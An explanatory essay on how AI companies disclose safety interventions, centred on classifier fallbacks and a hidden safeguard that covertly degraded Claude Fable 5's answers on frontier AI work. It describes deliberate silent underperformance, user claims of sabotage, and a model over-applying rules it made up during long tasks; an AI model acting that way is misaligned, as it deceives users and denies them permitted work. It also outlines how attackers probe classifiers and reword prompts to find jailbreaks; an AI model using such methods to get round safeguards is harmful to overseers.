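# How AI companies should disclose and explain safety interventions that users dislike

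## Safeguards that users notice, and what a company can tell them

A safeguard is a measure that restricts what users get from a product in order to prevent harm. Companies that offer AI chatbots and coding assistants use safeguards to stop people from using them to build a biological weapon, for example, or break into a hospital's computers. Most people notice a safeguard only when it gets in their way. The company then has to decide what to tell them about it, and when.

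Even an ordinary question can trigger a safeguard. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5. The next day a writer asked it "What is protein?" The question set off a safeguard meant for weapons programs, and the system switched to a less capable model, as the writer recounts in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer.

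Switching models is one of several things a company can do to a request. Anthropic has used all of the following since June 2026:

- The model refuses. The developer trains it to decline dangerous requests, and the refusal appears in the chat like any other answer.
- A classifier blocks the request. A classifier is a smaller automated system that checks requests and answers and can stop the main model from responding. On the Fable models, attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning end this way, with no substitute answer, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.
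- The system passes a flagged request to a different, usually less capable, model. This is fallback, and it is what happened to the protein question.
- The main model answers, but worse than it could, and the user hears nothing about it. Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard of this sort against work on frontier AI development, as Fortune (2026) reported, and Anthropic gave up the secrecy within days.
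- The developer limits a skill in training. An Anthropic spokesperson, Edwin Wee Arbus, wrote that the company had done this to Fable 5.2 for some AI research skills, such as kernel work (low-level code for AI chips), which left it roughly level with the lesser Opus 5.5. The exchange appears in Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*.
- The company withdraws a feature or a whole model. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone on June 12, 2026, after the US government put export controls on it, and restored it on July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order restricted access by foreign nationals, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.
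- The company keeps an ability for people it has vetted. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and organizations that want Mythos, the less restricted form, apply through verification programs for the life sciences and for cybersecurity, as described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

These safeguards differ in what a company can disclose. The system can report a block or a fallback when it happens. When a skill has been limited in training, there is no event to report, so a user who gets poor code can't tell a deliberate limit from an ordinary failure unless the company announced the limit beforehand.

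### Classifiers and the safety margin

Most of the friction with Fable has come from classifiers. A classifier scores how likely each request is to be harmful, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It checks the answer together with the request while the model is still writing. A first check that uses little compute covers all traffic. This check can flag harmless exchanges without affecting users, because a flag only sends the exchange to a slower, more accurate check, which determines whether to refuse. In one version, about a tenth of traffic went on to the second check.

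Any threshold will produce both false positives, which are harmless requests that the safeguard blocks or limits, and false negatives, which are harmful requests that get through. Anthropic deliberately lowers the threshold, which reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Requests range from plainly safe to plainly dangerous, with ambiguous ones in between, such as a request to find security holes in a program, which defenders and attackers both make. Anthropic blocks the dangerous and ambiguous requests, plus a further band that is probably harmless. This band is the safety margin, which the company made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

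The margin also limits the harm from jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get past the safeguards. A minor jailbreak often unlocks only answers within the margin, which are of little use to an attacker. The drawback became clear in June, after Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

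A false positive can come from where the company drew the line or from how well the classifier follows it, and a user deserves a different explanation in each case. A classifier can become more accurate without any loss of protection. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, against 0.38% for an earlier system, and their testers found the new one harder to break. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules from which its biology classifier learns, retrained it, and measured about 85% fewer biology fallbacks, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back after that update, because the company intended them to. Telling a virologist only that the classifier is getting more accurate would be true, but it would not explain why their request was blocked.

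### Who receives the notices

A notice is the message that tells a user a safeguard has acted on a request. Even when the classifier is good, nearly everyone who gets a notice is innocent. As an example with hypothetical numbers, suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 sessions are dangerous, and that the classifier catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would then flag about 10 dangerous sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones.

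- Dangerous sessions flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- Harmless sessions flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000
- Harmless share of all flagged sessions: 10,000 ÷ 10,009.9 ≈ 99.9%

The classifier in this example is useful because a flag raises the chance that a session is dangerous a hundredfold, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Even so, about 999 of every 1,000 flagged sessions are not dangerous.

Catching more of the dangerous sessions would hardly change the result, since there are only ten to catch. The false-positive rate matters far more, and it would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for half of the notices to reach dangerous people. The refusal rates in Cunningham and colleagues are well below the example's 1%, though they cover a much narrower set of topics than Fable's classifiers do. A rate of 0.38% would flag about 3,800 harmless sessions, and 0.05% would flag about 500. Even at the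 lower rate, about 98% of notices would go to innocent people. The assumption most open to challenge is that dangerous sessions are so rare. If there were 1,000 of them in the million, the innocent share at the original 1% rate would drop to about 91%. It could drop much further for distillation, where somebody sends a model huge numbers of requests to train a competing model on the answers.

But for the rare, catastrophic misuse that the biology safeguards are meant to stop, a notice that treats the user as a suspect will be wrong roughly a thousand times for every time it is right. It makes sense to write the notice for someone who has done nothing wrong, and to state what the system did without mentioning the user's intentions. An accusation could also be wrong about what the user did, because Fable's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored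 memory. Anthropic warns on its help page that text the user never typed can cause a block.

The same arithmetic applies to penalties. Anthropic charges for certain requests in biology, distillation and frontier AI development that it blocks before any answer appears. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that its false-positive rates are lowest in these categories. Unless attackers account for a large share of the flagged requests in these categories, most of the people who pay the charge will not be the attackers it is aimed at.

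False positives also fall more heavily on some specialists. At launch, Anthropic put the share of Fable 5 sessions with any fallback at under 5%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from deeplearning.ai, reports that the testing firm Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and that evaluators counted refusals on about 35% of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long tasks. Benchmarks contain many hard professional questions, so they are a fair guide to a biologist's work, though a poor one to ordinary use. An average across all users would have told that biologist almost nothing about what to expect.

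### What a company can disclose, and when

Disclosure is several separate acts, spread over time, and a company can do one well and skip the next.

The first disclosure is the announcement, made on or before the day a safeguard takes effect. Users want to know what the product will not do, preferably before they pay for it. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 listed the topics that would trigger a fallback, named the model that would answer instead, and warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests.

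A company should notify users when a safeguard acts, because that is when they need to know whether they are getting the answer they asked for from the model they chose. The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 failed this test. Anthropic had technically announced it in a 319-page system card (the document a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, risks and safeguards), but did not plan to notify the people it affected.

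The user may next ask why this request triggered the safeguard. Rob Patro, a computational biologist, maintains a program that estimates gene activity from RNA sequencing data. In *Fable is not a useful model* (2026), Patro describes asking Fable to plan a rewrite of that program in another programming language. The system immediately flagged the request on safety grounds and offered the weaker Opus 4.8. Patro could see that a safeguard had acted but still wanted to know what had triggered it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), developers who reach Fable through the API, the interface for building other software on a model, get a refusal category with each block. A category narrows down the reason but does not tell someone like Patro which part of a long request looked dangerous.

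A user who thinks a decision was wrong may want to appeal it. Anthropic invites users to report blocks that seem mistaken and says the reports help it narrow its safeguards. This may spare other users the same mistake, but the company doesn't promise to rule on the reported request. Its verification programs come closer to an appeal for professionals, but they check who the user is and what the work is for, not whether a particular block was correct.

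Users can learn from published figures whether other people are blocked too and whether the problem is improving, but those figures depend heavily on what the company counts. In its August post, Anthropic defined false positives as cases where the classifier fires on content outside the topics it is meant to cover. A vaccine researcher's harmless virology question falls within those topics, so blocking it counts as correct under that definition, and an error rate calculated that way would exclude such blocks however often they happened.

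An apology, if there is one, comes last. Users want to know whether the company accepts that it was wrong and whether anything will change. In June, Anthropic said of the hidden safeguard, "We made the wrong tradeoff", in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison recorded on his weblog. The company also said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 every time.

### Trust, acceptance and later compliance

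People who argue for or against disclosure often have different effects in mind. One is trust in the company, which is a belief about how it behaves where users cannot check. Another is acceptance of a particular safeguard, which a user may dislike but still think reasonable, or at least within the company's rights. A third is later compliance, which means that users follow the rules and leave the safeguards in place instead of evading them or switching to another product.

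In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert grants that the visible biology and cybersecurity filters can be frustrating, but finds that Anthropic was within its power to impose them and did so consistently. Lambert lost trust over the safeguard on AI development, calling a model that loses intelligence without notifying its user "categorically misaligned", but still accepted the visible filters. Willison, by contrast, welcomed the end of the secrecy but still thought Anthropic should drop the whole category of refusals on AI development.

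What people do next is harder to predict from either. In November 2026, the developer Pietro Schirano complained that Claude models try to sabotage machine learning research, and said he had built an add-on that sends Claude's work to rival models, as Pearl reports. Arbus replied the next day that Anthropic does not degrade answers about AI research when serving them, and disclosed the limits set in training. He later attributed some of the wider complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude over-applies rules it generated for itself during a long task. People were also sharing screenshots of the June system card, which was long out of date. Schirano is one user, and taking work to a competitor breaks no rule. But he had already rerouted the work when the explanation arrived, and a survey asking whether users find a notice fair would have missed that.

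Companies also need to interpret records of users' behavior carefully. On its help page, Anthropic tells people who fall back again after returning to Fable that editing the earlier message often helps. A nurse who rewords a question about a drug dose is following that advice, but in the company's logs the second attempt may look much like an attacker testing the safeguards for a gap.

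## Telling users that a safeguard has just acted

Users who don't know that a safeguard has acted can't reword the request, take it elsewhere or report a mistake. Companies' notices range from a message in the chat to a line in a log file. The less visible ones help only people who already suspect that a safeguard has acted and know where to look.

### From a message in the chat to an answer on request

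The most visible form of disclosure is a message that interrupts the conversation. When a safeguard flags a request to Fable in the Claude apps, the app switches to the weaker Opus model and shows the user a notice. The conversation stays on Opus until the user picks Fable again. According to Anthropic's help page, users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user chooses whether to edit the request or send it to Opus. This setting gives users the most control because they learn about the block before another model answers.

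For some flagged requests to the GPT-5.6 models of 2026, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, tells the user that the request needs additional safety checks, which can take extra time, and offers the option to retry with a faster, less capable model. If the checks find that the answer isn't safe to give, the user sees "This content can't be shown." According to OpenAI, several recent requests that looked risky can also trigger these checks, which may then apply to every request from the account. The message still refers to "this request", so a developer who wants help with a page layout could keep rewording that question even though earlier requests triggered the checks.

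A less intrusive option is a label next to an answer showing which model wrote it. Someone rereading the conversation can then tell which answers to double-check or ask for again, but the label doesn't explain why the model changed.

Some interfaces hide the label behind an icon. In October 2025, a ChatGPT subscriber described a tiny "i" on the desktop site that, when hovered over, showed that GPT-5 had answered instead of the chosen GPT-4o (forum thread opened by Diana, 2025, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*). The subscriber found no sign of the switch in the mobile app. An icon like this lets users who already suspect a switch confirm it, but few others would find it.

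Most people never see the refusal category the API returns, but a program can act on it immediately, for example by retrying on another model or alerting a person.

The weakest form of disclosure is to tell users which model is active only when they ask the chatbot. Users have to think to ask, and the answer may be wrong, because a language model produces statements about its own identity the same way it produces any other text. A participant in Diana's thread quoted OpenAI's help page as warning that such statements "can be mistaken or generic" and telling users to rely on the label instead.

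### One safeguard in several products

The same safeguard can produce several of these signals, depending on where the request comes from. Anthropic (2026) replaced its hidden safeguard with a visible fallback and, on June 11, 2026, corrected the Fable 5 system card to match. Section 1.5 of the corrected card describes what happens in each type of product when a classifier flags a request. The last row below instead describes Cursor, another company's code editor, based on a support reply on Cursor's forum in *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*.

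| Where the request comes from | What happens | What the user or developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on the web, desktop and mobile | Opus answers automatically | A notice naming the model |
| Messages API | The API blocks the request, unless the developer has opted in to fallback | A refusal reason with a category, or a record of the fallback in the response |
| Some other Claude interfaces | Opus answers automatically, and developers can't change this | An event in the session record |
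| Cursor | Opus answers | Nothing in the editor, but Opus charges appear in the usage and billing breakdown |

Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, follows the same pattern as the apps, so a programmer using Fable there would see a notice. In Cursor, the request would still be marked as Fable 5. According to the support reply, others had also asked for an indicator, and its writer had logged a request for one. Anthropic can report a switch to the company that builds the editor, but the programmer will see a notice only if that company chooses to display it.

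### Signals for software agents

An agent is a program in which a model works through a long task on its own, running tools and reading the results. Often nobody is watching. A notice in ordinary prose would sit unread in a transcript, or the program might process it as part of the work. The agent's software therefore needs a signal in a fixed place and format.

Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* explains that a blocked request returns a normal response with the stop reason "refusal". A field in the response gives the category (cybersecurity, biology, frontier AI development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, or general harms), though it can be empty. The response also includes a sentence of explanation. Anthropic advises developers to display this sentence but not to build software around its wording, which may change.

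The refusal category affects what the program should do next. The program can switch to a recommended fallback model after a cybersecurity refusal, but a reasoning-extraction refusal has no recommended fallback, so the developer has to change the prompt. That prompt may only have asked for an output field called "reasoning".

A refusal isn't an error, so a program that checks only for errors will treat it as a success with an empty answer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error with the code "cyber_policy" for requests that look like suspicious security work. Ordinary error handling will catch that, but a program that automatically retries after errors could send the flagged request repeatedly. This could lead OpenAI to limit the account's access, which it does when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds.

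A model change mid-task is harder to track than a refusal. Suppose a developer asks an agent running on Fable 5 to rewrite an online shop's login system. The job takes 200 requests, at two a minute. The developer has turned on Anthropic's default fallback with streaming, which delivers each answer as the model writes it.

- Fable answers requests 1 to 119, and each response names Fable as the model.
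- Just before request 120, the agent reads a test file full of sample attacks on the login page. The cybersecurity classifier stops Fable partway through its answer. The API inserts a marker that names the old model, the new one (Opus 4.8) and the category. Opus continues from the text that Fable had written, without Fable's reasoning behind it.
- Requests 121 to 200 go straight to Opus. The API remembers for about an hour which model took over, to avoid paying for a likely refusal every time. These responses have no fallback marker, because no classifier stopped anything. Only the model name and the usage record show the change.

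A program that counts fallback markers would report one affected request, although Opus wrote or finished 81 answers, about 40% of the run. A program that records the model's name when each answer starts would count more of them, but would still misattribute request 120, which Fable started and Opus finished. Anthropic also warns that the API may try the original model again at any time, so the software has to check every response.

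With that record, the developer can review everything after request 120, or remove the test file and rerun the second half on Fable. Without fallback, the run would have stopped. In Managed Agents, an Anthropic product for running agents, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, so someone who started the job in the evening might find in the morning that it had been idle all night.

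Researchers who test models need the same record, because a benchmark score for Fable may partly measure Opus. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation tool, lets testers set a fallback model and passes the refusal category on to them.

### OpenAI's safety routing in September 2025

OpenAI started with the weakest form of notice when it began moving some ChatGPT messages away from the model the user had picked. Users were already sensitive about model changes. GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, and OpenAI let paying subscribers go back to GPT-4o after complaints that GPT-5 felt cold. In an update that August, which Willison (2025) recorded, chief executive Sam Altman also promised to "make it more transparent about which model is answering a given query".

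On September 2, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, such as when "our system detects signs of acute distress", whichever model the person had selected. OpenAI said that in its tests reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. The post also covered parental controls and expert advisers, but didn't mention whether users would see the switch. The developer Manton Reece (2025) called it a good change and regretted only that it hadn't come sooner, though he was writing about the announcement, before anyone had experienced the routing.

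Late that month, users noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. The Decoder reported that they had identified one called "gpt-5-chat-safety". A user named Lex tested the router and found that it often redirected harmless emotional or personal prompts, as well as questions about the model's persona or awareness. It seemed to send requests for things that might be illegal to another model.

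Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained the system in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on September 28. OpenAI was testing a safety router that could switch models for individual messages when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". Each switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

Turley presented this as something OpenAI had already mentioned, which was strictly true because the September post gave acute distress only as an example. But readers of that post would have expected the router to act in a crisis, whereas "emotional topics" could include a breakup, a eulogy or a chapter of a novel. Heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be for ChatGPT to change models.

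In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield described paying subscribers' anger that they couldn't turn the routing off and that it was hard to tell when it happened. One wrote that the menu for choosing a model was now "basically UI theater". Nield compared the experience to watching television with the parental controls locked on and no children in the house. A clear notice would have dealt with the secrecy, but subscribers would still have objected to losing their choice of model and to how broad the trigger was.

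OpenAI first changed which model received sensitive messages. On October 3, it updated GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, to handle distress better. It also began sending sensitive messages to that model instead of the slower reasoning models when the user had chosen a non-reasoning model or automatic selection. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for that day repeat that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*, the company measured a 65–80% drop in answers that fell short of its standards for these conversations.

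According to the help page quoted in Diana's thread, OpenAI also added a label under the reply that read "Used GPT-5", with a line about handling sensitive topics with extra care. This was better than having to ask the chatbot, although the subscriber who went looking for the label found only the hover icon. But it didn't end the argument, because some people in the thread were convinced that safety was a pretext for saving money on GPT-4o. One claimed to have screenshots of rerouted messages with nothing sensitive in them. The label gave the same general reason every time, so users couldn't tell from it whether the router had judged a particular message correctly.

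### Rerouted coding requests in 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), published on February 5, warned that the system might automatically reroute programmers' requests with elevated cybersecurity risk to the older GPT-5.2. Developers who thought the system had misjudged them could report the error or apply for verified access. A companion post, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), acknowledged that the monitoring might affect legitimate developers and security professionals while the company adjusted it.

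*Ask HN* (2026), posted on the forum Hacker News a week later, describes a Codex subscriber's experience of the tool becoming slower during the afternoon, with a "very different feeling". The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 named as the model. A later comment, apparently by the same person, says the switch happened again even after verification. This is one user's account, and the log entry shows which model answered but not why. The account fits the safeguard that OpenAI had announced, and it illustrates why users need a notice when a request is rerouted, even if the launch post said that some requests might go to another model.

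OpenAI's later message about additional safety checks fixes much of this. The user decides whether to move to the weaker model, and OpenAI promises that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control".

### What the Model Spec and Claude's constitution require

In Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to help as well as it can or else make clear where it is falling short. The clause, quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, rules out "deceptively sandbagging", which means deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best available. Claude may keep its reasons private, but Anthropic wants it to refuse openly, as a "transparent conscientious objector".

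In the October 27 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises "further transparency when we further adapt model behavior in significant ways", for example through system messages (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request) or because of local laws. A month earlier, the company rewrote its guidance on refusals to favor "safe completion", in which the model gives whatever help it safely can, and said this should make answers more transparent around safety boundaries. In August 2026, it added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its release notes.

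Neither document probably covers the classifiers and routers around the model. *Claude's Constitution* applies to Anthropic's "mainline, general-access Claude models", and Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes a classifier block from a refusal by the model. After a fallback, Opus can comply with the clause on sandbagging by doing its best, even though the user gets a less capable model than the one they chose.

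OpenAI makes a similar division. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior and assigns safeguards against risks from frontier capabilities to another document, the Preparedness Framework. Still, OpenAI itself made the transparency promise in the spec, and replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 mid-conversation changes the behavior a user gets. OpenAI could reply that each model behaved as the spec requires. Turley even said the goal of the routing was answers "aligned with our Model Spec."

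The purpose of these rules favors the broader reading, because someone who unknowingly relies on a worse answer is in the same position whether the model held back or a router switched models. Both companies have made promises about the surrounding systems, but only on help pages. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states that "All fallbacks are transparent", and OpenAI's promise about Codex covers a single control. A firmer commitment would be a rule in the main documents requiring the company to tell users at the time whenever any system blocks, replaces or weakens an answer.

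Such a rule would also have to deal with outside developers' products, such as Cursor. The Model Spec encourages these developers to follow OpenAI's transparency principles but doesn't require them to, because the principles may not make sense in every case. It adds that users can always get a transparent experience in OpenAI's own products.

### Whether notices annoy or shame people

There is a reasonable case for not telling users that a safeguard has acted, at least when they are in distress. Someone who has just written about wanting to die may take a notice to mean they said something wrong, and stop talking. They may also try to switch back to the old model, which would matter because GPT-5 gave 39–52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o on average, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

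A company can tell users that it has switched them to another model without letting them switch back. When OpenAI switched users in September 2025, it neither notified them nor let them switch back, but a notice alone would not have returned anyone to the riskier model. Whether a notice makes users feel ashamed depends largely on its wording. The interface could show only "Used GPT-5", without implying that the user did anything wrong, and put the reason one tap away. On its page about the Codex checks, OpenAI tells users that seeing a notice doesn't by itself mean they have broken its policies. It would be useful to include that in the notice.

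Silence is also bad for users who aren't in distress. Conversations that point to suicide or self-harm are so rare that detecting them remains an open research problem, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. With a trigger as broad as "emotional topics", most of the people rerouted will be in no danger. A novelist whose dialogue suddenly goes flat might spend the evening rewriting the prompt if she isn't told that the model has changed.

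How much notices annoy users depends mostly on how often they appear. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05% for their weapons classifiers. At that rate, a notice would appear about once in 2,000 requests, which few people would mind. ChatGPT's router judged every message separately, so a banner at each switch could have become very annoying in a long conversation about a divorce. One message at the first switch and a small label on each later answer would be easier to tolerate. The Claude apps come close to this because the conversation stays on the weaker model after a fallback, so there is only one change to announce. If users still see notices constantly, the safeguard is probably acting too often, and hiding the notices would make that harder for users to report.

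OpenAI could test whether the objection holds for people in a crisis by showing the label to a random half of the users it reroutes. It could then compare how many in each group end the conversation and how many open the crisis resources.

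## Safeguards hidden from users, and the Claude Fable 5 case

Claude Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that gave users no sign when it acted. It weakened certain answers and left users to assume that these were the model's best work. Anthropic gave up the secrecy within about two days, but five months later users were still accusing the company of sabotage.

### Two days in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It wrote in the system card that it would limit Fable's help with developing the most advanced language models, including work on the systems that prepare training data, the infrastructure for training across many computers, and the design of AI chips. Fable would still answer such requests, but less well, because Anthropic would alter the request or adjust the model, with no fallback and no notice to the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison,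 2026) quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky models without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic argued that a technical limit would also work on people willing to break the terms.

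The backlash began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype meant to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, suggested that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would now get worse help.

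According to Understanding AI, Anthropic announced late Wednesday evening that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 instead. It corrected the system card on June 11 and recorded the change in the card's changelog. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the company had kept the restriction but no longer hid it.

### Anthropic's reasons for hiding it

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic wanted to release Fable quickly and reasoned that hiding the safeguard should spare more innocent users. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be broader than a hidden one and therefore catches more harmless requests. Anthropic now calls this the wrong tradeoff, but other AI companies could easily find the same reasoning attractive.

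When a safeguard is visible, attackers can see which attempts failed and keep rewording their prompts until no notice appears. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong the day after the launch, cites an automated attack from the UK AI Security Institute that repeatedly rewrites prompts based on whether Anthropic's classifier flags them. The attack found jailbreaks that work on many different requests. A hidden safeguard that only makes answers slightly worse gives attackers no such clear signal.

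Hiding the safeguard slows probing but doesn't prevent it, especially in AI development, where results are often easy to measure. For example, a developer who asks for faster chip code can time it. Suppose an ordinary answer is poor 5% of the time and a weakened answer is always poor. If ordinary failures are independent, three in a row would happen by chance only once in 8,000 tries. A very hard task could also produce three failures, so the attacker would want to send a disguised version of the same request and compare the results, which a well-funded lab can afford to do.

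In the comments on the LessWrong essay, one reader predicted that Chinese developers would detect the weakening within hours. Another doubted it, because someone who has never seen Fable's best work on AI research has nothing to compare the answers with. The doubt is reasonable if the weakening is slight, but a slight weakening doesn't slow a competitor much. So for work with measurable results, the company can't easily make the safeguard both strong and undetectable.

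A visible safeguard probably needs a wider safety margin, because attackers who find the boundary will look for useful answers just outside it. How much wider depends on the classifier. After Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%, and the remaining ones stayed visible. Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1 describes a wider margin for cybersecurity, but the company also began letting all users search source code for vulnerabilities. The company can therefore narrow a visible safeguard where it decides the risk is acceptable.

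Anthropic acknowledged that a visible safeguard takes time to get right, and it hid this one so that it could launch quickly with few false positives. It could instead have accepted more false positives at first, launched later, or launched without this limit. Sparing innocent users is a respectable reason to hide a safeguard, and a much stronger one than meeting a launch date.

Making the safeguard visible probably increased false positives. Goldman reported that Anthropic warned of this when it announced the change. One commenter on the LessWrong essay was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking suspect math in a published machine learning paper, and said the work was good enough that they wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice. But the 0.03% estimate for the hidden version covers all the traffic that the safeguard would affect, harmless or not, so it isn't a false-positive rate.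 Anthropic would have had trouble separating the harmless traffic from the rest, because people can't report a mistake they don't know about.

Even if hiding the safeguard reduced the number of innocent people affected, each of them could lose more. If a user loses five minutes to a visible false positive, because they read the notice and carry on with Opus, but loses an hour to a hidden one looking for a bug, then a visible safeguard could affect twelve times as many innocent people without wasting more time in total.

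Hiding could compare favorably if the weakening was so mild that a harmless request still got a better answer than Opus would have given. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original card's promise that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests", but users had no way to check whether it did.

The LessWrong essay also asks why, if hiding safeguards works so well against jailbreaks, Anthropic didn't hide the ones for biology and cybersecurity, where misuse seems more dangerous. Anthropic's explanation doesn't address this.

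### What users and researchers lose

Hiding a safeguard leaves users unable to correct a mistake or get help elsewhere, and it also deprives the company of complaints. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, feedback from annoyed users had helped Anthropic make its earlier classifiers more precise. Without that feedback, a hidden safeguard could stay inaccurate or even spread to new topics, and outsiders would see only that the model had become worse at something.

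Hidden safeguards also make outside tests unreliable. If an academic asked Fable to improve a training pipeline and got a weak result, the score might reflect the safeguard more than the model's ability, and there would be no record of a fallback. Some safety researchers look for models that deliberately underperform while appearing to help. In the same system card, Anthropic assesses the risk that its model could undermine research at other AI developers. An outside researcher who caught Fable deliberately underperforming could not have known whether the model had gone wrong or was working as Anthropic intended.

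The uncertainty also put off people whom the safeguard might never have affected. According to the LessWrong essay, almost none of its author's friends in safety research could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, so they were very hesitant to use Fable.

Users also hadn't agreed to receive weakened answers. Anthropic could point out that customers had accepted terms banning the development of competing models, but a customer who reads such a ban would expect the company to refuse the work or close the account, not to provide deliberately worse work without saying so. People flagged by mistake might not have broken the terms. Interconnects noted that Fable cost twice as much as Opus, so these customers could have paid extra for an ability that Anthropic was withholding.

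Anthropic also stood to gain from slowing its rivals. It had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch, according to Goldman. A heading in Anthropic's system card refers to the "competitive use safeguards", which fits either a safety or a commercial motive. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was allowing itself to use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

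Anthropic's answer is that other developers may lack adequate safeguards. That would justify treating careful and careless developers differently, but the company described its safeguard as targeting types of work, such as chip design, regardless of who was doing it. This design doesn't prove a commercial motive, since a company can't easily judge a customer's safety practices from a request, but it gives outsiders little reason to rule one out. Secrecy would also have kept them from seeing whom the safeguard affected in practice.

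Several critics objected more to the secrecy than to the restriction. In Interconnects, Lambert asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests openly, as it did a day later. A business can decline to sell a service, and customers who know this can buy it elsewhere. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thought that Chinese developers might find it "nearly impossible" to speed up their own models with Fable even after the change, according to The Next Web. If he is right, the restriction didn't need secrecy to work.

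This position is easier to defend than the hidden safeguard was, but a notice doesn't address the objection that reserving the best models for a few companies concentrates too much power, and Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Critics can at least collect examples of what a visible safeguard blocks and argue about those.

### A paragraph on page 13

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the policy, on page 13 of a 319-page system card. As commenters on the LessWrong essay pointed out, the company could have said nothing, and outsiders would have found the weakening hard to detect. The disclosure reached the press on the first day and succeeded in informing journalists and people who study AI companies.

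It was much less useful to customers. In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic listed the areas its classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It promised to tell users whenever a request in those areas went to Opus. The list left out frontier AI development. A customer who read the post carefully would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic always told users when a safeguard changed Fable's answer. That customer would probably have been better off with no list than with one that only looked complete.

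A company can disclose a safeguard to the public in a published paragraph without disclosing it to the user. Even a customer who had read page 13 would have known that Anthropic was weakening some answers, but not which ones.

### How often suspicion would be right

Suppose a user gets a poor answer from Fable while the hidden safeguard is running. The chance that Anthropic deliberately weakened that answer depends on how often ordinary answers are poor and how often the safeguard acts on that user's requests.

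This example assumes that 5% of ordinary answers are poor and that every weakened answer is poor. Anthropic estimates that the safeguard affects 0.03% of traffic, which the example treats as 0.03% of answers. The example also assumes that the targeted organizations produce 0.1% of traffic and receive all the weakened answers. The safeguard would then affect 30% of their answers (0.03 ÷ 0.1 = 0.3).

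- For an average user: 0.0003 ÷ (0.0003 + 0.9997 × 0.05) ≈ 0.6%
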